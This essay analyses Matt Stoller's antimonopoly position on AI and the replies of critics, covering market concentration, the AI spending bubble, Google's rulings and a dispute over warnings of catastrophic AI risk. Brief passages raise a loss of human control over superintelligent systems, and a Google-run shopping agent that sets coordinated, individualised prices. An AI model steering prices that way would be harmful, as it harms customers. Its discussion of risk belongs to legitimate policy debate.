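# Matt Stoller's antimonopoly position on AI: the main criticisms and his replies

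## What does Matt Stoller argue about AI?

Matt Stoller is an American writer and policy researcher who works on monopoly. He is research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington organisation he co-founded in 2020, which takes no corporate money. He writes BIG, a newsletter on corporate power, and hosts the podcast Organized Money with David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect* magazine. Earlier he worked for Congressman Alan Grayson, on Federal Reserve transparency and home foreclosures, and for the Senate Budget Committee. His book *Goliath* (2019) tells the history of US economic policy as a hundred-year fight between monopoly and democracy. He has backed policies of both Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican senator Josh Hawley.

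Stoller has set out his views on AI piecemeal, in interviews, newsletter posts and podcast episodes. As he would with any industry, he mainly asks who owns AI and what the owners can do to everyone else.

### Monopoly as a political problem

American antitrust law forbids monopolisation, anticompetitive mergers and agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The statutes are short and old, so much depends on what judges think their purpose is. Since the late 1970s, US courts have mostly applied the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality. A former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gave a version of this test in 2026 comments for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In that version, the test is whether conduct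 restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation.

Stoller belongs to the antimonopoly movement, a loose group of writers, lawyers and officials who see concentrated private power as a political danger as well as an economic one. Their hero is Louis Brandeis, who joined the Supreme Court in 1916 and thought monopolies were bad for innovation, business and workers. In WBUR's *More than money* (2022), Stoller said of companies like Google and Facebook, "They are competitors to the democratic state itself." He also objected to harms that don't necessarily affect prices. He said Americans have political freedoms, but in commercial life they put up with bribery, corruption and retaliation that have no place in a free society.

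The two views differ most clearly when a giant firm treats its customers well. A merger that lowers grocery prices but leaves hundreds of small suppliers with a single buyer may well satisfy the consumer welfare standard. An antimonopolist would still object, because the buyer can now ruin any supplier who complains.

Stoller and conventional antitrust law can still reach the same conclusion, as they did on Google. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search and online text advertising, and the judge did not need a theory of democracy to do so. *Matt Stoller Explains Monopolies* (2024), by the technology critic Ed Zitron, introduces a conversation on Zitron's podcast in which he and Stoller discussed the ruling, what a monopoly is, and how one behaves.

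### The wheel

In December 2023 Stoller told Derek Robertson, in an email interview for Politico's technology newsletter, that AI is "a business method, not a product" (*5 questions for Matt Stoller*, 2023). He compared it to the wheel. Trains, cars, toys and industrial machines all have wheels, but the United States has no wheel regulator and no wheel-specific laws. Lawmakers write rules for particular industries or rely on basic legal concepts such as fraud and deception. Stoller thought they should treat AI the same way.

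Stoller argued that anyone who wants to understand AI in search should look at the antitrust cases against Google, because those cases will settle how machine learning reaches the public and who else gets to innovate. Anyone interested in AI in health care, he said, should look at what the insurer UnitedHealth Group does with its unusual stores of data. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, he pointed to the market power of the chip designer Nvidia and to competition in cloud computing. Each case concerns control of something AI needs, whether customers, data or machines. He criticized "AI policy" as a separate field, calling it a substitute for "the grubby work of analyzing how markets and legal frameworks actually work".

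Stoller's underlying idea is that who controls a technology matters more than the technology itself. He and Sahaj Sharda had made the same point three months earlier in *The Google Search Trial* (2023), on the eve of the government's search trial against Google. *The Google Search Trial* opens with a passage from Leon Keyserling, who chaired President Truman's Council of Economic Advisers. Keyserling wrote that technical advances can serve the common welfare by giving people room for initiative and enterprise, or they can feed the growth of private monopoly. At the time of the trial, Google had roughly 90% of the search market and nine products with more than a billion users each.

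The wheel analogy rests on the assumption that any harm from AI will arise in a particular use, where the rules for that industry can address it. This fits a biased hiring tool or a dishonest chatbot, but it is less clear that it fits everything people fear from AI.

### Existing law, and one very new law

Stoller rejected laws written specifically for AI, but he does want new legislation. In the same interview he proposed that no corporation be allowed to exceed $100 billion in market capitalisation, and no existing statute does anything like that. He also wanted the government to separate YouTube from the rest of Google. He named fraud, deception and antitrust, but he gave no theory in the interview of who pays when an AI system injures somebody.

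Some of Stoller's allies have set out a more detailed programme. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) propose using the law of networks, platforms and utilities, industrial policy, public options (services that government offers alongside private ones) and cooperative governance. The two law professors thank Stoller, among others, for helpful conversations, but that does not mean he shares all their proposals.

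The principle that ordinary law should apply to AI has since gained practical importance. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

Stoller based the size cap on a theory about innovation. He told Robertson that big companies "only deploy technology that doesn't disrupt their business", and cited generative AI as proof: Google invented it but held it back, and OpenAI, a much smaller firm, released it to the public. He said engineers at the largest technology companies spend most of their time in meetings or asking for permission, which is why Microsoft, despite its talk of leading in AI, "can't even fix Outlook search". Breaking up the companies, he argued, would release the knowledge trapped inside them. OpenAI's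 private valuation has since gone far past $100 billion, so the cap would now apply to OpenAI too if it counted private companies.

### The bubble

By the autumn of 2025, Stoller was writing about AI as an investment boom. That October, China decided to impose sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals used in high-end chips and much other hardware. In *Monopoly Round-Up* (2025), an issue of BIG, Stoller called this the most important monopoly story of the week because it let Beijing decide who could build AI data centres. He thought it mattered so much because a bubble in generative AI was supporting the US economy.

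Stoller called AI "a genuine technological innovation" and did not want to belittle what machine learning can do. He distinguished engineering advances from patterns of investment. He argued that a small number of people at a few very profitable firms had bet on an enormous build-out of data centres, and that because those firms control so much of the economy's profit, they had committed the country to the same bet.

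His example was Meta. Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook because he believed virtual reality would be the next great computing platform, and the company spent $45 billion on it, mostly at a loss. All the profit still came from social networking. Investors did not mind, and Zuckerberg's fortune doubled to more than $200 billion. A firm with a protected source of profit can misjudge its market on that scale and still make the next large bet, while a competitive firm would be in serious trouble.

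This is a good argument that concentrated firms *can* waste vast sums without correction, but a weaker one that they are doing so now. Few people ever wanted Meta's virtual worlds, while generative AI has found hundreds of millions of users, as the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) points out. There could still be a bubble, because investors can overpay for something that works, and railways are the usual example. But the case for one then has to rest on what the data centres cost and what they will earn, which the comparison with Meta doesn't show.

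Stoller and Dayen discussed some of that financial detail in *The AI Bubble Everyone Wants To Pop*, an episode of their podcast Organized Money. Their guests were Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, who had written a paper on data centres called *Bubble or Nothing*, and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute. They talked about how companies finance data centres, including through credit default swaps (contracts that pay out when a borrower fails to repay), and what might follow if the bubble burst.

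### Google as a central planner

In January 2026 Stoller published a post in BIG about Google as an "AI-powered central planner". It is the most detailed example of his belief that a dominant firm can use AI to extend its existing power. In a command economy, a central planner sets prices that would otherwise result from many separate decisions by buyers and sellers. Stoller worries that a private company could end up in that role. He starts with the access that Gemini, Google's AI model and assistant, has to personal data, then follows the argument through a deal with Apple and a set of shopping agents to the prices that competing retailers charge.

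Dayen covered the same plan on 26 January in The American Prospect (2026), and many of the details come from his column. The inferences in the column are Dayen's, though he and Stoller had just done an episode of their podcast on the subject.

Google holds people's Gmail messages, search and YouTube histories, and Google Pay records. Dayen compares an assistant that can draw on all of this to a shop clerk who knows everything a customer has browsed, discussed with friends and perhaps bought. Google says it will get consent for this.

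Google also agreed to supply the Gemini model that powers Apple's Siri, the assistant on every iPhone. Gemini already runs on Android phones, so the deal clearly extends Google's reach. Dayen concludes that Google gains the information from practically every phone in the world. That conclusion is premature, because whether Google receives what people tell Siri depends on the terms of the deal and on where the software runs.

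Shopping agents connect this to retailers. At the National Retail Federation's conference that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Dayen describes as essentially a chatbot that helps customers find what to buy. Walmart, Target, Home Depot, Gap, Wayfair, Etsy and Shopify signed up as partners, as did Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal and Stripe. Each retailer's agent carries the retailer's own brand, so customers may not know that Google is behind it. The system's advertised features include "cross-sell" and "upsell" modules, a tool that chooses which offers each person sees, and dynamic pricing.

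Individualized pricing follows fairly directly. Lindsay Owens of Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, was among the first to warn about it, and Google replied publicly that its direct offers allow only discounts and "cannot be used to raise prices". Dayen replies that a discount means little when the seller also sets the list price. If a shop lists a $100 rug at $120 and the agent offers only some customers $20 off, Google can truthfully say that its tool never raised a price, but everyone else pays $20 more than before.

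The last step would turn a shopping assistant into a planner. Suppose a customer would pay up to $60 for a blender that Walmart and Target could each sell at a profit for $40. If neither store can see the other's offer, both have a reason to go below $60, since the lower price wins the sale. If one company's system quotes for both stores and has data on the customer's limit, that reason disappears, because the system can quote $60 for both. Dayen expects the two stores' agents to converge on a price for each person, and he says this is price-fixing, which "remains illegal even if an AI bot does it". He also worries that customers whose batteries and orange juice arrive automatically on schedule will soon stop looking at what they cost.

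The scenario is plausible as a forecast of incentives, but it goes well beyond what was happening in January 2026, as Dayen more or less admits. Owens compared shopping through Google's AI at the time to shopping online in Microsoft DOS, and retailers could still leave if Google grew too greedy. The scenario also requires Google's system to set prices, or at least steer them, and a retailer might use the assistant but still set its own prices. The law is less settled than Dayen suggests. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and two shops that reach the same price by using the same software have not obviously agreed on anything. A court would want evidence that each had joined knowing what the other was doing. The example therefore gives some reason to doubt Stoller's confidence in existing law. But it doesn't depend on his movement's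 more contested ideas, since a supporter of the consumer welfare standard would object just as strongly to coordinated prices.

Stoller also says in the post that such an assistant has real value, which suggests he doesn't think AI is useless. His argument depends on the assistant being good, because nobody would let a bad one handle their email and shopping.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

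Stoller's portrayal of Google has changed. In 2023 he portrayed it as a slow-moving monopolist that had invented generative AI but would not release it. In January 2026 he portrayed it as putting AI everywhere, and doing so alarmingly well. The two portrayals can be reconciled by his earlier remark that big companies deploy only what leaves their business undisturbed. A chatbot that answers questions threatens Google's search advertising business, while a shopping agent fed by Google's data threatens nothing Google owns. Still, the complaint that monopolists hold AI back requires different evidence from the complaint that they will use it to run everything, and a critic may fairly ask which one Stoller is making.

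His tone about AI investment also changed. In 2023 he told Robertson, "AI probably isn't overhyped, but the policy discourse is," and did not mention an AI bubble. Two years later he started his argument from the bubble. He has not contradicted himself, since he distinguishes the engineering from the investment, but his emphasis has moved from what monopolies fail to build to what they overbuild and might control.

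### Two objections

Critics often target the antimonopoly movement in general rather than Stoller by name. Pro-scale critics are economists and commentators who think rapid progress in AI needs large firms, or at least does not suffer from them. They object that antitrust enforcement would slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. Barnett, who sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI, is attacking the movement's view, which Stoller shares. AI safety writers want policy to address the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. They object that people who think as Stoller does dismiss this risk as company marketing.

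## Would antitrust enforcement slow the development of advanced AI?

Pro-scale critics make two arguments against the antimonopoly movement, often together. The argument from scale is that frontier AI costs so much that only very large, very profitable companies can pay for it, so breaking them up would slow progress and help China. The argument from displacement is that new technology topples dominant companies anyway, so antitrust enforcement is unnecessary. The two are in tension, because critics who make both are defending the size of Google or Microsoft as a national asset while predicting that it won't last.

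### The argument from scale

A company that trains a frontier model pays for chips, electricity and researchers before it has any customers, and the cost of training is the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model. Such fixed costs favour companies that can spread them over many customers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can also cover them with profits from advertising, software and cloud computing while they wait for AI to make money.

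Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2026 that those four companies spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. Three of the four, along with Apple, were targets of the House antitrust investigation that Stoller, in *Congress Gets Ready to Smash Big Tech Monopolies*, called "remarkable and historic" in 2020. So the companies whose power he has long wanted to reduce are largely the ones paying for the AI boom.

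How much this damages his position depends on the remedy. If a court made Google sell YouTube, Google would lose advertising income but keep its AI laboratory and data centres. The $100 billion cap on company size that Stoller proposed to Robertson in 2023 would be a bigger obstacle. Four companies are spending $700 billion a year, an average of $175 billion each. At that rate, a company at the cap would spend the equivalent of its entire market value in about seven months, and no lender would finance that. Frontier models would have to come from consortia, from government, or from methods that need far less computing power. Stoller made the proposal when spending was much lower, and it is hard to find a defence of it that takes account of today's spending.

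The scale argument does not show that an AI developer and a large platform must be the same company. Barnett describes a division of labour in which large platforms supply money and computing power while independent developers supply expertise, usually on non-exclusive terms. He is defending these partnerships, and he objects that the Justice Department wanted Google to give notice of every investment it made in an AI company. But his evidence also helps Stoller. OpenAI has reached the frontier largely on rented machines. Myers West lists deals worth $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. A developer can evidently stay independent if someone else with enough money is willing to build the data centres.

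### One firm or four

A made-up example illustrates the effects of having more competitors. Suppose training a frontier model costs $10 billion and each attempt has a 30% chance of finding a much better method. Suppose also that customers would pay a monopolist $60 billion in total, and that price competition between four firms would cut this to $36 billion for the same service.

| Invented figures | One firm | Four firms |
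|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Total revenue | $60 billion | $36 billion |
| Left after training | $50 billion | a loss of $4 billion |
| Chance that at least one firm finds the better method | 30% | 76% |

Four firms spend $30 billion more than one firm does, mostly on duplicated work. Customers save $24 billion, and the chance of a breakthrough rises to 76%, because all four firms fail only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The industry as a whole loses money, so one firm would probably drop out. The remaining three would share $36 billion in revenue, and $12 billion each is enough to keep them going. Together they would have a 66% chance of a breakthrough.

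The 76% figure depends on the firms trying different things. If they all take the same approach, they tend to fail together, and the extra $30 billion buys little besides lower prices. The monopolist could run four different projects itself and still have $20 billion left, so the pro-scale critics are right that a monopolist has the means to innovate.

Stoller argues that antitrust enforcement would not slow AI development, citing Google's delay in releasing generative AI. This is a single case, though an important one, and it is better evidence for the value of having rivals than for breakups. OpenAI released generative AI to the public before Google did, with Microsoft's money and without any court order.

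### Is the money well spent?

Stoller could also answer that much of the spending is a bubble. If so, a remedy that reduced it would harm the country less than the critics suppose. Organized Money's *The AI Bubble* (2025), an episode with the financial commentator Herb Greenberg, discussed why the same few companies repeatedly appear on both sides of the data-centre deals. In a later episode with the writer Cory Doctorow, Dayen and Stoller speculated about how the boom would end.

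Testimony from Myers West, who has been a guest on the podcast, gives this view some solid support. AI companies invest in one another and then buy from one another, so a shortfall at one could quickly spread to the others. OpenAI alone has more than a trillion dollars of such commitments. The consultancy Bain estimated that the industry needs $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030 to fund its current rate of growth. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer said the costs were getting harder to justify because the spending wasn't producing useful features for customers. Money spent on data centres can't be spent on factories, and small businesses have already trimmed their investment plans.

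Some of this evidence is ambiguous, since a company that spends its annual AI budget by April has staff who use AI much more than it planned. The phrase "little revenue", from the blurb for one Organized Money episode, is now out of date. Myers West herself grants that AI companies' revenues are growing quickly, though she adds that they sell their models at subsidised prices.

Her figures on debt also complicate the argument from scale. Analysts at Morgan Stanley project that the large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. Borrowing has to cover much of the rest, so monopoly profits alone do not pay for AI. Lenders could in principle back smaller companies instead, but they lend so freely partly because the borrowers have such large profits.

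A harder problem for Stoller is that overbuilding may come from rivalry. Myers West blames both a concentrated market and a perceived race between the leading companies. A true monopolist would have no one to race and could build at its own pace. In the example above, going from one firm to four adds $30 billion in duplicated costs, and a breakup that put more companies into the race might well add to the overbuilding. Stoller's example of Meta's virtual worlds suggests that concentration makes mistakes last longer, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes them.

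Antitrust enforcement might matter most after a crash. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares the AI boom to the railways and warns that dominant firms could buy their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. Blocking those purchases would not reduce anyone's research budget today, but it could discourage some investors, who value the option of selling a struggling start-up to a company like Google.

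### China

The China argument adds time pressure to the argument from scale. Its proponents say that American companies lead because they have the most money for computing power, and that antitrust enforcement would take some of that money away while Chinese companies face no such restraint. They think losing the lead would be worse than tolerating a few monopolists. The AI Now Institute, which Myers West co-directs, complains that this reasoning makes any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic, like blocking the Apollo programme. The argument has a long history, and Laskai and Foster (2024) point out that worries about national security have often frustrated attempts to break up large American companies.

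Stoller's own reply on AI and competition with China is hard to find, but his allies have given one. In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, Lina Khan (2025), who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, argued that the best way for the United States to stay ahead is to promote competition at home. She was writing just after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had produced a model close to the best American ones for far less money. A Brookings commentary (2025) drew the same lesson. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University that is outside the movement, also agreed. It warned that letting incumbents entrench themselves could leave the United States at a long-term disadvantage, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to look for disruptive methods that get round American export controls.

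All of these replies are about the long run, while the critics are worried about the next few years. A breakup could easily cost an AI company two years of confusion and still leave the country with a healthier industry in twenty. Anyone who expects the decisive advances within three years will not find much comfort in that, and I suspect—

though neither side puts it this way—that much of the quarrel over antitrust is really a quarrel about dates.

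The American lead looks short. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, according to security researchers, China's Zhipu AI could match American models at finding security bugs, though Anthropic and OpenAI remained ahead at other tasks. A short lead is a reason not to risk a disruption, but also a reason to doubt that outspending everyone keeps a country in front. At the time, the US government was limiting access to the most advanced American models, which gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. It evidently does not put the race above every other aim.

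### The argument from displacement

Barnett argues that companies tend to lead digital markets for long periods and then lose their lead suddenly. Cisco was the most valuable company in the world in March 2000 and is no longer among the largest. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived. Facebook's share of American teenagers fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, while TikTok's reached 67%.

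The examples are weaker than they look. Cisco's share price collapsed, which is different from losing customers to rivals. Nokia and BlackBerry lost to Apple and Google. In the survey behind the Facebook figures, Instagram, which belongs to the same company, rose from 52% to 62%. Technology does unseat incumbents, but often another giant replaces them, and sometimes the incumbent has already bought the replacement.

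For AI, the favourite example is DeepSeek. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of antitrust intervention, published *DeepSeek Shows There's No AI Monopoly* after the start-up reportedly spent just $5 million on computing to rival the leaders. That figure covers a training run but not the research that led up to it. ICLE's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* adds that several years of boom have produced no durable market power and no demonstrable harm to competition. This is a fair point against anyone who predicted a quick monopoly, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once investors stop subsidising prices.

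These two arguments conflict. If $5 million is enough to catch up with the leaders, the country doesn't need Google's profits, and if it takes $700 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the next DeepSeek is not going to displace Google. A critic can reconcile them by saying that the giants pay for the newest models and imitators build something as good six months later for much less. That is coherent and may well be how the industry works. But the critic can then no longer claim that the incumbents will fall, only that imitators will hold their prices down. If imitators push prices too low, they also take away the profits that were supposed to pay for the next model.

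A six-month lag may matter more in some uses than in others. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, a post by the economics writer Noah Smith, gives the example of cybersecurity. If attackers use the best available model, defenders have to buy one at least as good, and the top companies can charge both heavily. Zhipu's progress at finding bugs is some evidence against this argument.

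### What past cases did

Antimonopolists have a good answer to the displacement argument: some incumbents lost their dominance partly because of government pressure. Stoller has written a history of American monopoly policy, but it is hard to find a passage where he applies the old technology cases to AI. Others have made the argument in detail.

The Justice Department pursued IBM from the end of the 1960s until the early 1980s and then dropped the case. The book chapter *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020) argues that the case worked, though people usually remember it as a huge waste of time. Under pressure from the case, IBM began to sell its software separately from its machines. Until then, independent software companies had to compete with software that seemed to come free with the computer. The chapter more tentatively suggests that the case also influenced how IBM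 launched its personal computer, which left room for Microsoft. Showalter (2025), a lawyer at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, makes a similar argument about IBM and extends it to AT&T, whose control of the telephone network had held back modems.

This is decent evidence that enforcement can open a market, though we can't know how the 1970s would have gone without the lawsuit. By the chapter's own account, the government managed the litigation badly and should have had a clearer theory from the start. IBM also changed its behaviour without a breakup or a verdict, so its case is much better evidence for steady pressure on conduct than for a cap on size. AT&T did break up, and critics who favour scale can point to Bell Labs, the AT&T research arm that invented the transistor. Monopoly profits had funded the lab, and it never regained its old standing. Google's AI research has a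 similar source of funding.

### Noah Smith's criticism

Smith is the only critic here who names Stoller. He mentions him twice in Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, neither time in connection with AI. Smith first lists Stoller with Lina Khan and Elizabeth Warren as figures better known than Barry Lynn, the movement's founder. He then cites Stoller's post "An Abundance of Sleaze", which attacked the circle around Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*, as an example of the movement's habit of accusing opponents of being paid by corporations.

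Smith's broader complaint, that the antimonopoly movement blames monopoly for everything and so picks the wrong targets, does bear on this question. He once championed stronger antitrust and still fears the power that AI companies might gain. He proposes profit as a test, reasoning that a company that makes no profit is not controlling its market. By that test, the tech giants' advertising and cloud businesses deserve attention, but the loss-making AI developers don't yet. The test can mislead in a young industry, because a company may lose money for years in order to dominate later.

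Smith also gives the example of the airline JetBlue, which the Biden administration stopped from buying its rival Spirit. Spirit then went out of business, 17,000 people lost their jobs, and the industry became more concentrated anyway. This should worry anyone who plans to block mergers after an AI crash, because refusing to let a giant absorb a failing AI company preserves a competitor only if the company can survive by itself or find another buyer.

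### The Google ruling

A court has already considered the displacement argument, in the Justice Department's search case against Google. After winning the case, the department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying other companies to feature its search engine. In September 2025 he refused both requests. He did ban exclusive distribution deals, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025).

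The ruling, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, acknowledged that Google was still dominant, that no rival had taken market share from it and that no new competitor had entered the market. Mehta relied on a forecast that generative AI "may yet prove to be" a game changer, and he preferred to let the market work.

But he did not leave AI entirely to the market. The ban on exclusive deals covers Google's Gemini assistant as well as its search engine. According to The Sling, an antitrust commentary site, Google also can't use its Play Store or Maps to coerce phone makers. These rules are meant to stop Google from repeating in AI what it did in search, without limiting its research spending. They fit Stoller's belief that ordinary antitrust cases will determine how AI reaches the public, even if the remedy is much milder than he would like.

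The ruling also allows a rough test of the claim that enforcement slows AI down. Between early 2025 and early 2026, while Google was dealing with this judgment, it and the other three big spenders raised their data-centre investment by 71%. Litigation and limits on conduct did not stop the boom. These figures can't show whether a breakup would have, because there hasn't been one. *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that by October 2026 a second judge had also found Google to be a monopolist, this time in advertising technology, and had also declined to break it up. Nobody knows how much faster or slower AI would have developed if Chrome had gone to a new owner.

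The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that Mehta's court is prepared to reconsider banning Google's payments if competition does not substantially recover.

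## Does Stoller dismiss catastrophic AI risk, and is he wrong to?

Stoller wrote about AI for years without saying much about extinction. When he told Robertson in 2023 that the policy discourse was overhyped, he was mostly complaining about "AI policy" as a field. It is hard to find a passage from before September 2026 in which he asks whether AI could kill many people. By then a resignation had made the subject hard to avoid.

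Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic that month after three years training large models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and "gambling with our lives". Within days the post had more than 110 million views. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

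### What Stoller wrote

In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) argued that executives at the top AI companies had "engineered a slow-motion panic over AI". The essay first appeared in BIG on 11 September, and the investigative news site The Lever republished it within days. Stoller called the claims about extinction extraordinary. He linked the people making them to the network that once surrounded Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He called effective altruists a "quasi-religious order". But he granted that "this technology's capabilities are improving, and some dangerous events have happened recently".

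People distrust these warnings for different reasons. Some think the danger is unreal. The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, stated flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race, though he thought the idea might help the movement against big tech. Others think companies exaggerate the danger for profit. A third group accepts that the danger may be real but objects to companies using it to ask for rules that suit them.

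Stoller heavily discounts catastrophic AI risk, mainly because of who is talking about it and what they stand to gain. His position is closest to saying that AI companies exaggerate the risk, since he accuses them of engineering a panic, which means trying to make people more frightened than they would otherwise be. He also accuses the companies of exploiting the fear, and The Lever's editors treated that as his central point. Their version of his essay calls letting AI companies decide how they are governed "the more immediate danger", which allows for a later one. His concession about capabilities and dangerous events is also hard to reconcile with outright denial.

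Stoller blames executives for the panic, but his main example is a man who quit one AI company and accused two of recklessness. He introduces Hubinger as "another 20-something Anthropic employee", though Hubinger heads a research team. If the people giving these warnings really are quasi-religious, they presumably mean what they say. Executives could still be exploiting their employees' sincere fears, but then somebody has to find out whether the fears are justified.

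### The case for suspicion

There are good reasons to distrust a company that warns about its own product. Calling a product dangerously powerful implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. Talk of future disaster can also draw attention away from present harm, or lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Stoller added that Anthropic was about to go public at a valuation of several trillion dollars, which would make many of its worried employees very rich. He also thought the AI companies were probably losing money, under pressure from one another and from cheaper Chinese models.

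Scherer, of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly research group, made a related argument on the LPE Project's website, writing that employers use the threat of replacement by AI to push workers into harder, less secure and worse-paid jobs. Some companies that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. Scherer allowed that these employers may have believed what they said about AI, but saying it helped them either way.

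Scherer explains well how a claim can be useful to a company whether or not it is true. But the argument is about AI replacing workers, not causing human extinction, and a company that rehires its staff shows only that it replaced them too soon. A few such cases are not enough evidence for Scherer's larger conclusion that the true risk to jobs comes from the financial bubble and not from automation.

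In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport accused the leading laboratories of "doom trolling". He wanted them to behave like normal consumer product companies by explaining the benefits of their tools, justifying the costs and affirming that they do not intend to cause existential damage. As a computer scientist, he assured readers that companies could build revolutionary products on generative AI without moving towards catastrophe. A promise about intentions would not reassure many safety writers, who mostly fear an accident.

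After Coxon's resignation, Newport became angrier. He wrote that employees of an American company were saying they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, but he thinks the pursuit of it does harm, and he called for outside intervention because he considers the people involved "far too weird" to act reasonably. His theory differs from Stoller's in that he thinks AI researchers are sincere and deluded, which means they could frighten the public without a commercial motive.

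A more useful objection is that warnings about AI may not be independent of one another. Ian Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, traced much of the alarm to one community, which formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and asked who checks the people who assess the warnings. If those people and the ones giving the warnings all learned from one another, ten warnings may provide little more evidence than one.

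### What the safety writers answer

Replies to Stoller by name are hard to find, even in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, the newsletter Transformer, or LessWrong, a forum where many safety writers publish. Others have answered the general charge that Big Tech is behind the warnings of catastrophe. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the truth may be more worrying than a conspiracy, because some developers are terrified of their own work while others race ahead regardless.

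Casey Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) granted most of the case for being suspicious of AI companies' warnings. Newton, a technology journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the companies could reasonably be accused of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. He still wanted people to take the warnings seriously. The warnings may be true even if the companies benefit from making them.

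The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and treats anyone's motives or personality as unimportant when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction. It also notes that chief executives had recently stopped talking about superintelligence, though their research had changed little. This helps Stoller, because if companies' warnings come and go with the politics, they are poor evidence about the danger. But anyone who discounts OpenAI's warnings for that reason should also discount its silence and its reassurances.

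Some people who warn about AI have no obvious stake in the companies building it. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Soares now runs, and was warning about superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, is a weaker example because he later joined Anthropic, another AI company.

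Safety writers also don't reliably defend the AI company closest to them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described Anthropic as a frustrating company whose safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate. He doubted that Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill was clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The industry also funds both sides of the debate over safety warnings. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) reported signs that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the idea that the warnings are a "psyop", a covert campaign to manipulate the public. Johnston acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

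If the panic was a marketing campaign, it was a risky one, because few companies would choose advertising that makes senators want to ban their product. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "ill-advised" for the company to go public then.

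### How much should a warning count?

How far a warning should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. The reader then multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

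| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who gains from alarm | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 5.6% |
| An employee who gives up money after seeing something at work | 10% | 2% | 5 | 21% |
| An employee who gives up money but already held the view | 10% | 8% | 1.25 | 6.2% |

The executive would probably have given the warning anyway, so it raises the reader's estimate of the risk by less than one percentage point. Stoller is right to give executives' warnings little weight. But the estimate doesn't fall below 5% either, because an executive's readiness to give the warning anyway isn't evidence that it's false. Readers still need some other way to decide how dangerous AI is.

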